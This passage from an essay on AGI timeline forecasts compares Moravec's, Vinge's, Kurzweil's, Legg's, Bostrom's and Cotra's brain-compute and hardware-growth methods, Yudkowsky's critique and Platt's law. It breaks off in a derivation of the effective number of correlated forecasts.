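In September 2026 the Financial Times interviewed Legg as he launched an institute for public discussion of AGI. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival, but he now thought recent declarations of it by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI were premature.

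He raised his estimate ten weeks later. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) dates the change to 25 November, and Inc. Russia reports a rise from 50% to 65% for AGI by 2028, without the word "minimal". Both outlets link the change to a run of results that month, chiefly a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. A mathematician had produced the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and independent researchers had confirmed it by computer.

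Under Legg's definitions, such a proof is evidence about the upper end of human ability, where full AGI lies. The systems of 2025 fell short of minimal AGI because of much more ordinary weaknesses, and a machine could help prove a famous conjecture and still be bad at learning a new job. The proof matters to his 2028 date mainly if systems that good at research also help their developers fix those weaknesses sooner.

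## Later forecasts that used the same method

Estimating AGI's arrival date from the brain's speed takes so few inputs that anyone can redo the calculation, and several people have. Their results range from 2004 to 2052, so the shared formula alone doesn't explain why the four forecasters agreed on the late 2020s.

### Bostrom's range

Bostrom published his version in the same year as Moravec's paper. He used a high and a low figure for the brain's speed. For the high figure he counted connections, as Kurzweil did:

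- 100 billion neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10^17 operations per second

The low figure was Moravec's 10^14. Sandberg had worried that the cortex does more computing than the retina. Bostrom suspected the opposite, because the retina's task, detecting edges, is simpler and evolution has probably optimised it more thoroughly.

He also took the ratio of memory to speed and the explanation of why AI had stagnated from Moravec. He thanks Sandberg and Hanson in his acknowledgements. Both had commented on Moravec's paper that year, so some of the same people were the first to check both calculations.

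Bostrom compared these figures with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second.

| Brain speed (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 (counting connections) | 2015 | 2024 |

He added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. Using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, he expected the hardware up to two decades earlier than Moravec did, because he didn't require it to cost $1,000.

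Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after about 2012, so the later dates in the table are less secure than they look.

For the software, Bostrom expected researchers to copy the brain's learning rules. He cited an experiment on newborn ferrets in which the part of the brain that normally handles sound became sensitive to visual features after receiving signals from the eyes. If one area of cortex can take on another's function, a few general learning rules may account for most of what the cortex does. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about these rules to copy them within fifteen years, also by 2012.

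He presented all this as a case for superhuman AI by 2033. Readers could easily take that as his forecast, so in 2008 he added a postscript saying he put the chance below 50%.

His hardware dates were good. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure by 2005, and by 2022 a Japanese supercomputer could do about 10^17 operations a second. Neither machine was close to human-level AI, which is unsurprising because the formula didn't account for software.

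### Ten thousandfold uncertainty about the brain

Estimates of the brain's speed did not converge over the next two decades. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, reviewed the question in 2020. He concluded that the brain probably performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOPS, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* (2022). Moravec's 1988 figure is at the bottom of that range and Bostrom's high figure is at the top.

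| Estimate | Connections | Operations per connection per second | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10^14 | 500 | about 10^17 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith (2020), central case | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 |

The estimates differ mainly in the assumed number of signals each connection between neurons carries per second. Bostrom and Kurzweil assumed 100 to 200, while Carlsmith assumed about one, which is closer to the average rate.

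A range of 10^13 to 10^17 covers about thirteen doublings, or twenty years of progress at 18 months per doubling. Carlsmith chose it partly because most of the experts he consulted gave figures within it. It is therefore a fair summary of informed opinion, but not a measurement we could use to determine which of the 1990s forecasters was right.

### Training a system instead of running it

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to *run* a mind, while Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, estimated the computing needed to *train* one. A modern neural network learns from a vast number of examples, which takes far more computing than running the finished network. Alexander calculated that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on the sort of computer that can run it would take decades or even centuries. This explains why having a supercomputer faster than a brain isn't enough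 to produce a mind.

Cotra's 2020 report forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started with Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain and multiplied it by ten in case AI is less efficient. She used the result to estimate how large a network would have to be and how many operations its training would take.

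The computation needed to train a human-level system depends partly on how long the system must act before it finds out whether it did well. A slot machine player finds out within a second, but the founder of a company might wait ten years. Cotra didn't know how much learning from such delayed results human-level ability requires, so she made estimates for three lengths of time. She also made three estimates from biology, which gave her six "anchors" in all.

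| Anchor | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Everything a brain computes while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Everything animal brains computed during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |

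The remaining 10% allows for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

The growing-up anchor is the simplest, since it multiplies the brain's speed by the billion or so seconds of childhood and adolescence. It has also held up worst. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and developers passed 10^24 soon afterwards without reaching human-level AI. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so the anchor probably leaves out most of the computation behind human intelligence.

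The evolution anchor multiplies the time that animals with neurons have existed (10^16 seconds) by the number alive at any moment (10^20) and the computing each one does (10^5 operations per second). It treats every animal as a nematode worm, because nematodes far outnumber all other animals. The result is best understood as an extreme upper limit.

To turn these totals into dates, Cotra estimated when somebody could afford them. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of national income. These assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50%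 by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Alexander was uneasy about how well the anchors agreed. The highest is 10^17 times the lowest, yet four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, partly because dates depend on the logarithm of the requirement, as in Moravec's calculation. The anchors also share every assumption about prices, algorithms and spending, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

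### What went wrong with 2052

These forecasts were all wrong in the same direction. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In February 2026, Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that John Crox had compared Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model with data that the research group Epoch AI collected between 2020 and 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

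Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were fairly close. Most of the error was in the algorithms, which became about three times more efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had forecast. Her main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on harder problems. Later research found faster progress on harder problems, because researchers had already used up the easy improvements on old tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

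A rough calculation shows how much it matters. The central anchor of 10^33 operations is 10^10 times what GPT-3 took in 2020:

- at 3.6-fold growth a year, closing the gap takes 18 years, until 2038
- at 10.7-fold growth a year, it takes just under 10 years, until about 2030

Her own median was later than 2038 partly because she expected spending growth to slow eventually. Davidson had already added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought his median to 2043. When Crox reran his model with Epoch's figures, it gave 2030.

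The anchors attracted most of the ridicule but made little difference to the result. Alexander notes that the extreme anchors cancel out, so using only the one for a brain-sized network with feedback in hours or days gives nearly the same result. The weighted average of the six exponents is indeed about 33. As with the forecasts of the 1990s, the growth rate mattered more than the estimate of the brain.

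So the method now gives a date close to Kurzweil's and Legg's, but only after a correction that nobody could have made in the 1990s. The calculation is also different, because it is based on the largest training run a company can afford rather than the price of a home computer.

| Forecast | What had to match the brain-based figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | a $1,000 computer | 2020s |
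| Bostrom (1998) | the fastest supercomputer | between 2004 and 2024 |
| Cotra (2020) | the largest affordable training run | median 2052 |
| Cotra (2022) | her revised view | median 2040 |
| Davidson's model (2023), rerun in 2025 | the same, with measured growth and AI-assisted research | 2030 |

The 2030 date is also unconfirmed. Alexander's evidence for it is that it matches what people in the field now expect, but their expectations draw on much of the same data. Part of the gap between 2052 and Legg's 2028 also exists because the forecasts are for different events, since Legg's minimal AGI needn't transform the economy.

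### Yudkowsky's criticism

In 2021, before most of this was known, Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that nobody should have attempted the calculation. He wrote the essay as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, in which each new forecaster corrects the previous forecaster's mistake but makes the same underlying error.

He thought three things determine when AGI arrives:

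1. how much computing is available
2. how much researchers know about building minds
3. how much computing they need, given what they know

Yudkowsky argued that, of the quantities such a forecast needs, only available computing power has a reliable graph. In his view, the brain's speed doesn't show how much computation AGI needs, because evolution built the brain by methods that engineers won't use. He made a comparison with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, since brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argued that they use computation differently too, and that comparing their computation only seems more sensible because we know less about it.

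The analogy works against anyone who thinks AI will arrive as soon as computers match the brain's speed. It is weaker against a looser version of the argument, which he gives to his imaginary Moravec. In that version, evolution has no foresight, so once engineers have as much computing as it used, they should be able to find a working design without too much more. Computing also limits what AI researchers can try, as Moravec knew from his own robots, whereas no AI project of the time depended on reaching 20 watts.

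Yudkowsky also argued from history. In 1988, programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, and neural networks with more than a few layers didn't work, so Moravec couldn't have known that twenty years later AI would begin to depend on a separate and enormously expensive training phase. Yudkowsky expected the way AI is built to change again, making Cotra's estimate as irrelevant as Moravec's.

He also tested her assumption about algorithms against the past. If algorithms improve only as fast as she thought, researchers with 2006 techniques and roughly fifty times the computing power should be able to match any AI of 2021. He found this absurd, and her assumption about algorithms turned out to be the least accurate one.

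He had made the same mistake himself. He read *Mind Children* at twelve, and in 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control. He mentions this in the essay and says the method hadn't worked for him either. His is a fifth forecast from the 1990s that Moravec's book influenced, at least indirectly.

### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of Cotra's report, which was to estimate when one very wasteful way of building transformative AI would become affordable. If somebody finds a cheaper way first, AI arrives sooner, so her date is a soft upper limit. Cotra had made this point herself, but she treated the median as a central estimate because other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable data, might cause delays.

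This defence succeeds only if the wasteful way would work. Yudkowsky doubted it, and guessed that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to it was a strong contender. So far Karnofsky has been closer to right, since Alexander found in 2026 that more computing power had kept producing better systems at a mostly predictable rate.

Karnofsky also defended Moravec. He took the 1988 forecast to be AGI between 2010 and 2020, and called it impressive compared with the usual view at the time, that AGI was nowhere close and could be ignored. That is a low standard, and Karnofsky's own median of about 2060 would make Moravec at least forty years too early. Neither side of this argument mentioned that the dates in *Mind Children* were for hardware.

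In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method. He valued it for setting a limit on how late AI might come, a more modest use than predicting a specific year.

In 2026, Alexander judged Cotra and Yudkowsky each partly right. The change of method that Yudkowsky expected had not happened, and progress had been smooth enough to measure, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that people would reach AGI before the 2050s, either because existing methods succeeded early or because somebody found better ones. Alexander thought this was basically right, and that the existing methods were succeeding.

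### Always about twenty years away

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's report for a reason unrelated to brains. The report came out in 2020 with a median around 2050, which fits Platt's law. This joke, which grew out of Platt's complaint to Vinge, holds that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had tested a similar claim on 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one. He and Sotala then calculated how far ahead each date was when the prediction was made.

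Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. That is a large share for a ten-year window, since the predictions ranged from almost immediately to beyond 2100. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, fit the data poorly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

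Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Moravec and Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), under the same title, confirmed the error and said that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had published their data.

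Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's field. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everybody else. The share was therefore highest in the two groups that include Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse.

Armstrong's method gives these figures for the forecasts discussed so far:

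| Forecast | Year used | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | 2017 | 24 |
| Moravec (1998) | 2024 | 26 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2029 | 30 |
| Yudkowsky (1999) | 2020 | 21 |
| Legg (2009) | 2027 | 18 |
| Cotra (2020) | 2052 | 32 |

Only half of the six forecasts have horizons within the window of 16 to 25 years, but all six have horizons between 18 and 32 years. Kurzweil's forecast fits Platt's law exactly, as does Vinge's opening prediction of superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Yudkowsky suspects Vinge meant that prediction as a joke at his own expense.

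Such a habit could produce the agreement without any of the four copying another. Suppose each had no real information and simply named a year 25 years off. Vinge in 1993 would say 2018, Moravec 2023 and Kurzweil 2024. Legg, who formed his view around 2001, would say 2026. The last three dates fall within three years of each other, and Vinge's is five years before Moravec's. The 25 was picked to fit, but people who share a habit and write within a few years of each other will name similar years whatever the truth is. Tracing their citations would not reveal the shared habit.

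A calculation only partly guards against this. When the brain estimate can vary ten-thousandfold and the price of the machine is a matter of judgement, a forecaster can choose inputs that give a comfortable year without noticing that he has done so. Karnofsky answered that "a few decades" may simply have been a sensible guess during the past few decades. That may be so, but people also made this guess long before then, and a guess that stays the same in every decade doesn't help anyone judge which decade is more likely.

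Moravec's and Kurzweil's earlier forecasts are some evidence against a habit of always placing AGI 25 years away. Moravec looked about ten years ahead in 1976 and forty in 1988, and the midpoint of Kurzweil's 1990 window was 45 years away. Kurzweil and Legg have also kept their dates, which are now three and two years away, while someone who always said 25 years would now be predicting 2051. Moravec fits the pattern better, since he postponed his date in 2009 as the 2020s approached.

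## What the four forecasts share and where they differ

Citations can often show whether one forecaster borrowed from another, because the four men usually named the people whose numbers they used. Citations would not reveal whether they simply had a habit of placing AGI a few decades away. The table below breaks each forecast into its inputs. An input is "own" if the forecaster worked it out or chose it himself, "borrowed" if he took it from one of the other three, and "overlapping" if two of them used the same kind of input or some of the same data. A link is "documented" if the forecaster or his source notes name the source, and only "likely" if the two inputs are similar and he could have seen the other man's work.

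| Forecaster | Brain-compute estimate | Growth data | Type of machine | Reason for expecting software | Event forecast | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 instructions per second, from the retina (own) | 150 machines, 1900 to 1997 (own) | $1,000 computer (own) | AI improves as fast as researchers' computers (own) | Hardware for humanlike robots (own) | None of the other three (own) |
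| Vinge (1993) | None; reports Moravec's range for parity (borrowed, documented) | Moravec's 1988 curve (borrowed, documented) | No single type; networks and implants also count (own) | Trial and error on hardware faster than a brain (overlapping with Moravec, likely) | Greater-than-human intelligence (own) | Moravec, Good, von Neumann (own) |
| Kurzweil (1999, 2001) | 2 × 10^16 cps, from connections (own) | 49 machines, some from Moravec's data (overlapping, documented) | $1,000 computer (overlapping with Moravec, likely) | Brain scanning and neural networks (own) | A computer passes the Turing test (own) | Vinge, Moravec, Good, von Neumann (overlapping with Vinge, likely) |
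| Legg (2009) | None; thought computers were nearly fast enough (own) | Kurzweil's premise of exponential growth (borrowed, documented); supercomputer speeds (own) | Fastest supercomputers (own) | Brain research and machine learning (overlapping with Kurzweil, likely) | Roughly human-level AGI (own) | Kurzweil (own) |

Moravec borrowed nothing from the other three. His 1998 paper lists only two references, a review of very small electronic devices and his own forthcoming book. He did know Vinge's work, since they spoke at the same symposium in 1993, and the Carnegie Mellon server that hosts Moravec's website has a copy of Vinge's essay. But Moravec published his dates in 1988, before any of the others is known to have named a year.

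Vinge is at the other extreme, because both of his hardware inputs came from Moravec. Vinge himself chose the event he forecast and the years, and added the extra routes to it.

### Who cites whom

| From | To | What the second man took | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Vinge | The hardware curve and the range of ten to forty years to parity | Documented: Vinge cites *Mind Children* for both |
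| Moravec | Kurzweil | Data on old computers, and the idea that efficient programs need 1,000 times less computing than neurons | Documented: notes to Kurzweil's chart, and his 2001 essay |
| Vinge | Kurzweil | The word "Singularity" | Documented: Kurzweil credits him |
| Kurzweil | Legg | Exponential growth in computing and data | Documented: Legg said so in 2023 |
| Moravec | Kurzweil | The $1,000 computer as the yardstick | Likely: Moravec used it in 1988 |
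| Vinge | Kurzweil | The remark by von Neumann about a coming singularity | Likely: Vinge had quoted it in the 1993 paper that Kurzweil cites |
| Moravec | Legg | Some of the price history behind Kurzweil's trend | Likely, and only through Kurzweil |

Vinge and Kurzweil both borrowed from Moravec, and Legg borrowed from Kurzweil. No other borrowing among the four is documented. Vinge lists thirty sources, and Kurzweil's 1990 book is not among them. Legg's 2009 post does not mention Moravec or Vinge, although it is based on a talk he gave on "the singularity".

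Some readers treat the forecasters as one school. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in the introduction to his 2024 interview with Patel, calls GPT-3 the decisive public evidence for a "connectionist/Moravec-Legg-Kurzweil world". Connectionists expect intelligence to come from large networks of simple units that learn from examples. The label suits Kurzweil and Legg, but it suits Moravec less well because his estimate of the brain's computing power assumes compact programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time. Gwern leaves Vinge out, which is reasonable because the group shares a view about hardware and Vinge added no calculation to that view.

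### Swapping the inputs

Only Moravec and Kurzweil calculated when a $1,000 computer would match the brain, so theirs are the only inputs that a reader can exchange. Kurzweil's figure for the brain in 1999 and 2001 was much the higher:

- 2 × 10^16 ÷ 10^14 = 200
- log₂ 200 = 7.6 doublings
- 7.6 years at one doubling a year, or 15 years at one every two years

Kurzweil thought that errors of this size "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years". But eight to fifteen years is a large shift when the argument is that several forecasts agree on the late 2020s.

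The next table combines each brain estimate with each growth trend. Moravec's trend starts from the best machine in his table, the 1997 Gateway, and doubles every 16.5 months, that table's rate for the 1990s. Kurzweil's trend is his published formula.

| Brain speed | Parity on Moravec's trend | Parity on Kurzweil's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's, 10^14 | 2024 | 2017 |
| Kurzweil's, 2 × 10^16 | 2035 | 2024 |

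Moravec and Kurzweil each get 2024 by combining an estimate of the brain's computing power with a trend in computing growth. Kurzweil's brain estimate is 200 times as large as Moravec's, but his trend rises faster, and the two differences happen to cancel. With Moravec's brain estimate and his own trend, Kurzweil would have gotten 2017, seven years earlier than Moravec. With his own brain estimate and Moravec's trend, he would have gotten 2035, eleven years later.

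This depends on a doubling time of 16.5 months, which Moravec never stated. He wrote that computers were doubling in power every 12 months, and at that rate the middle column would show 2017 and 2024, the same as Kurzweil's. In that case, he and Kurzweil agreed about growth, but their parity dates differed by seven years. Their dates therefore either match by coincidence or do not match.

Kurzweil expected neural-network chips to be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation. At a 100-fold discount, the 2 × 10^16 calculations in his estimate of the brain's speed would cost as much as 2 × 10^14 ordinary ones. That is only twice Moravec's figure, a gap of one doubling, or one to two years.

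This match is unreliable because the allowance is a guess about the price of future chips and leaves the brain's own speed unchanged. Kurzweil also gave it as a minimum. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that analog circuits could be thousands of times more efficient, because a few transistors can do a calculation that takes thousands of transistors in a digital computer. At a factor of 1,000, hardware to match the brain would cost a fifth as much on his estimate as on Moravec's.

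Moravec could also claim a discount, because he wrote that a general-purpose computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task. With a tenfold saving for him and a hundredfold saving for Kurzweil, the gap widens again to a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings. Moravec had a reason not to take the discount, since he wanted general-purpose machines because researchers keep changing the task. But applying a hardware discount to only one of the two forecasts partly decides the result in advance.

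Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts are also hard to compare because they use different units. Moravec counted instructions, which include moving data and choosing what to do next as well as arithmetic, while Kurzweil counted whatever one connection does with one signal. Their growth trends also start at different levels. Kurzweil's formula gives almost four times as many calculations per second for $1,000 in 1997 as Moravec's Gateway gave instructions.

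The type of chip can matter as much to a forecast as the size of the brain estimate. In 2007, a writer for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, expected $1,000 to buy a machine that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed by about 2020. Two years later, graphics cards offered a couple of trillion FLOPS for about $500, and the writer thought a hobbyist could already build one. The writer was using the same brain estimate but hadn't foreseen how quickly graphics chips would improve.

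Most of the factor of 200 probably comes from one disagreement, about how much clever programming can reduce the computing needed. The Foresight Institute describes Kurzweil's figure as a conservative baseline, "with every advance made the hard way", and says Moravec assumed that the brain does many things inefficiently and that engineers can find shortcuts. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil credits Moravec and others with the idea that efficient programs need about 1,000 times less computing than the neurons they replace, but he didn't apply this reduction to his total. If he had, his estimate for the brain would have been 2 × 10^13, between Moravec's 1988 and 1998 figures.

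Moravec and Kurzweil used different inputs to estimate the brain's computing power, so a mistake about the size of the retina would not affect Kurzweil's total, and a mistake about how often connections carry signals would not affect Moravec's main one. But both then divided their totals by the computing power that $1,000 buys and extended a price history that they partly shared.

### Two ways to measure a brain

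Moravec's and Kurzweil's brain figures come from different evidence, but they may not be two checks on one quantity. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) calls Moravec's approach the functional method, which scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. Kurzweil's is a version of the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce what the brain does.

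These methods estimate different things. Moravec asked how fast a computer using its own methods must be to do the brain's work, and Kurzweil asked how fast it must be if it uses the brain's methods. Carlsmith treats both results as speeds that would probably be enough, and says that none of his methods leads directly to the minimum speed needed. Two such estimates can both be correct however much they differ, so neither confirms the other.

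Even so, the figures could have conflicted. If the retina had implied a much higher speed than the count of connections, something would have been wrong, because a program that merely copied the neurons would have needed less computation than Moravec's supposedly efficient one. His figure was lower, so this conflict didn't arise, but the same would have been true of any figure below 2 × 10^16.

Carlsmith put less weight on the functional method because he was unsure how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, and how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. Some recent deep neural network models of retinal neurons need more computing than older estimates suggested. He considered this weak evidence, but it counts against Moravec's assumption that 100 instructions per detection would be enough.

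Moravec's second check, based on memory, is less independent of Kurzweil's calculation than the first check is, because it also starts from 100 trillion synapses, which Kurzweil multiplied by 200. If the brain has 5 × 10^14 synapses, as Bostrom assumed, the memory check gives 5 × 10^14 instructions per second, five times Moravec's figure from the retina, and Kurzweil's total rises to 10^17, which delays parity by about two years on his formula.

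A third approach measures how fast information moves through the brain instead of how fast the brain calculates. Its unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a computer can follow links through a large network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* describes this approach as a "relatively independent complement" to the estimates of Moravec and Kurzweil. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the result into roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS, on the untested assumption that brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to calculation. Kurzweil's figure is inside this range, and Moravec's is about one-ninetieth of its lower bound.

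AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimates that a computer matching the brain's communication costs $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, whereas a computer running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed cost about $3 an hour at 2015 prices. The result favours Kurzweil, but the method is also closer to his than to Moravec's. Estimating the traffic between neurons requires knowing how many connections there are and how often they carry signals, and those were Kurzweil's inputs.

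The experts also overlap. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 people, including Sandberg and Hanson, who had both commented on Moravec's paper in 1998. He acknowledged that the way he found his experts may have favoured people who think matching the brain takes less computing. Sandberg and Hanson had criticised Moravec, so including them doesn't suggest bias towards him, but a field has limited capacity to correct its mistakes when the same few people review a question for 22 years.

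Speed may also be the wrong measure, since Carlsmith notes that it often isn't what limits AI and brain models. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, for example, didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths in his large brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Moravec did estimate the brain's memory, but he used that estimate to support his figure for speed.

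### The shared premise

All four men assumed that intelligence would arrive soon after the hardware. They meant different things by "soon".

| Forecaster | Hardware ready | Intelligence arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | 2020s | AI around 2020 in his letters; the hardest human skills by about 2050 in his paper | none to about 25 years |
| Vinge (1993) | no date of his own | by 2030 | not stated |
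| Kurzweil (1999) | 2019 | 2029 | 10 years |
| Legg (2009) | about 2009 | most likely 2025 | 16 years |

A gap of 25 years is long compared with the difference between their dates, but short compared with what other people expected. Moravec wrote that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable. Those researchers could have accepted every number in his hardware calculation and still rejected his conclusion. The dates in the 2020s therefore depend as much on the premise that intelligent machines will soon follow sufficient hardware as on any estimate of the brain.

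Their reasons for the premise varied more than their hardware inputs did. Moravec gave the most direct reason, telling Hanson that he considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI". Vinge gave the least support, because he offered no measure of how long the software would take.

Carlsmith gives a better argument for the premise than any of the four forecasters did. Training turns computing power and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write, so people with enough hardware can produce the program as well as run it. But the hardware must then be sufficient for training, which takes much more computation than running the program. Cotra tried to estimate this larger requirement.

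Moravec had partly anticipated this. In the 1998 paper he expected robot makers to train programs on big factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, and then copy them into every robot. For a robot that matched his estimate of the brain's speed, the factory computer would need to run 10^17 instructions per second. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, passed 10^17 FLOPS in 2020. So his plan was roughly affordable by the decade he named, but he did not estimate how much training a humanlike program would need.

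The four also shared a less obvious premise, that neurons don't do vastly more computing than their signals suggest. Each of them encountered objections to it in some form. Moravec answered Hughes about microtubules, and Vinge reported the conjecture of a ten-billion-fold gap. Kurzweil discussed Penrose's suggestion that tubules inside neurons do quantum computing. Legg asked a quantum physicist at University College London about similar claims and was told that they depended on assumptions that almost everybody in the field believed to be false.

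The forecasters differed over how much it would matter if neurons were more complex than assumed. Kurzweil calculated that if they were a thousand times more complex than he thought, parity would come only about 9 years later, and if they were a billion times more complex, about 24 years later. These delays are short because he assumed that growth in computing would accelerate. At a steady doubling every 18 months, they would be 15 and 45 years. Only Vinge thought that very powerful neurons might prevent the Singularity altogether.

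### How close the dates are

People can make the four forecasts agree almost perfectly on "by 2030" by choosing the right number from each. Moravec expected home computers to reach his estimate of the human brain's speed "before 2030". Vinge would have been surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030. Kurzweil named 2029, and the average of Legg's distribution was 2028.

Other choices are just as fair, and they give a different impression.

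| Forecaster | Chosen to agree | Middle or most likely year | The same, but for intelligence instead of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 2030 | 2024 | about 2050 |
| Vinge | 2030 | 2017 or 2018 | 2017 or 2018 |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Legg | 2028 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Spread | 2 years | about 12 years | more than 30 years |

Moravec's 2024 is the year his price table implies, and his 2050 is the date by which he expected machines to match the last human skills. Moravec's letters would justify an earlier year in the last column. Vinge's figure is the midpoint of his range.

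The phrase "by 2030" fits all four forecasts, but Vinge gave an outer limit, Kurzweil an expected year, Legg an average, and Moravec a date for hardware alone. Legg's 2009 distribution gave a better than one-in-three chance that AGI would arrive after 2029.

The full ranges of all four forecasts do overlap in the 2020s, but wide ranges overlap easily. Vinge's window is 25 years long, and any 25-year window that began between 1995 and 2030 would have included part of the 2020s. Because he was writing in 1993 about something he expected within a few decades, his window was almost certain to include part of that decade.

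The difference between forecasting human-level and superhuman intelligence would matter less if human-level machines led quickly to superhuman ones. Vinge thought they would, and Kurzweil wrote that a computer at the human level would "necessarily soar past it". In that case, Vinge's date for superhuman intelligence should fall shortly after the others' dates for human-level intelligence. Instead, the middle of his window falls seven years before Legg's most likely year and eleven before Kurzweil's.

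Among forecasts of roughly the same event, the two closest are Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2009 forecast, whose median works out at about 2027. They also have the most direct documented link, since Legg formed his view after reading Kurzweil's book. But the two men defined human-level intelligence somewhat differently. In 2001 Kurzweil included musical and artistic talent, creativity, emotional understanding and the ability to move through the physical world. Legg's 2023 definition required only the mental tasks that people can typically do, so a machine could meet it years before it met Kurzweil's.

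## How much evidence agreeing forecasts give when they are not independent

Legg had read Kurzweil, but his forecast may still add evidence to Kurzweil's. Statisticians measure how much with the effective number of forecasts, the number of independent forecasts that would provide as much information as a given set of correlated ones.

### Counting correlated forecasts

A forecaster's error is the year he names minus the year in which the event happens. Take n forecasters whose errors meet these conditions:

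- The errors average zero, so nobody leans early or late.
- All the forecasters are equally accurate, which means their errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared error).
- Any two forecasters' errors have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

To find the variance of the group's average year, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each of which is ρσ², and divide by n²:

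[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The average of m independent forecasts has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

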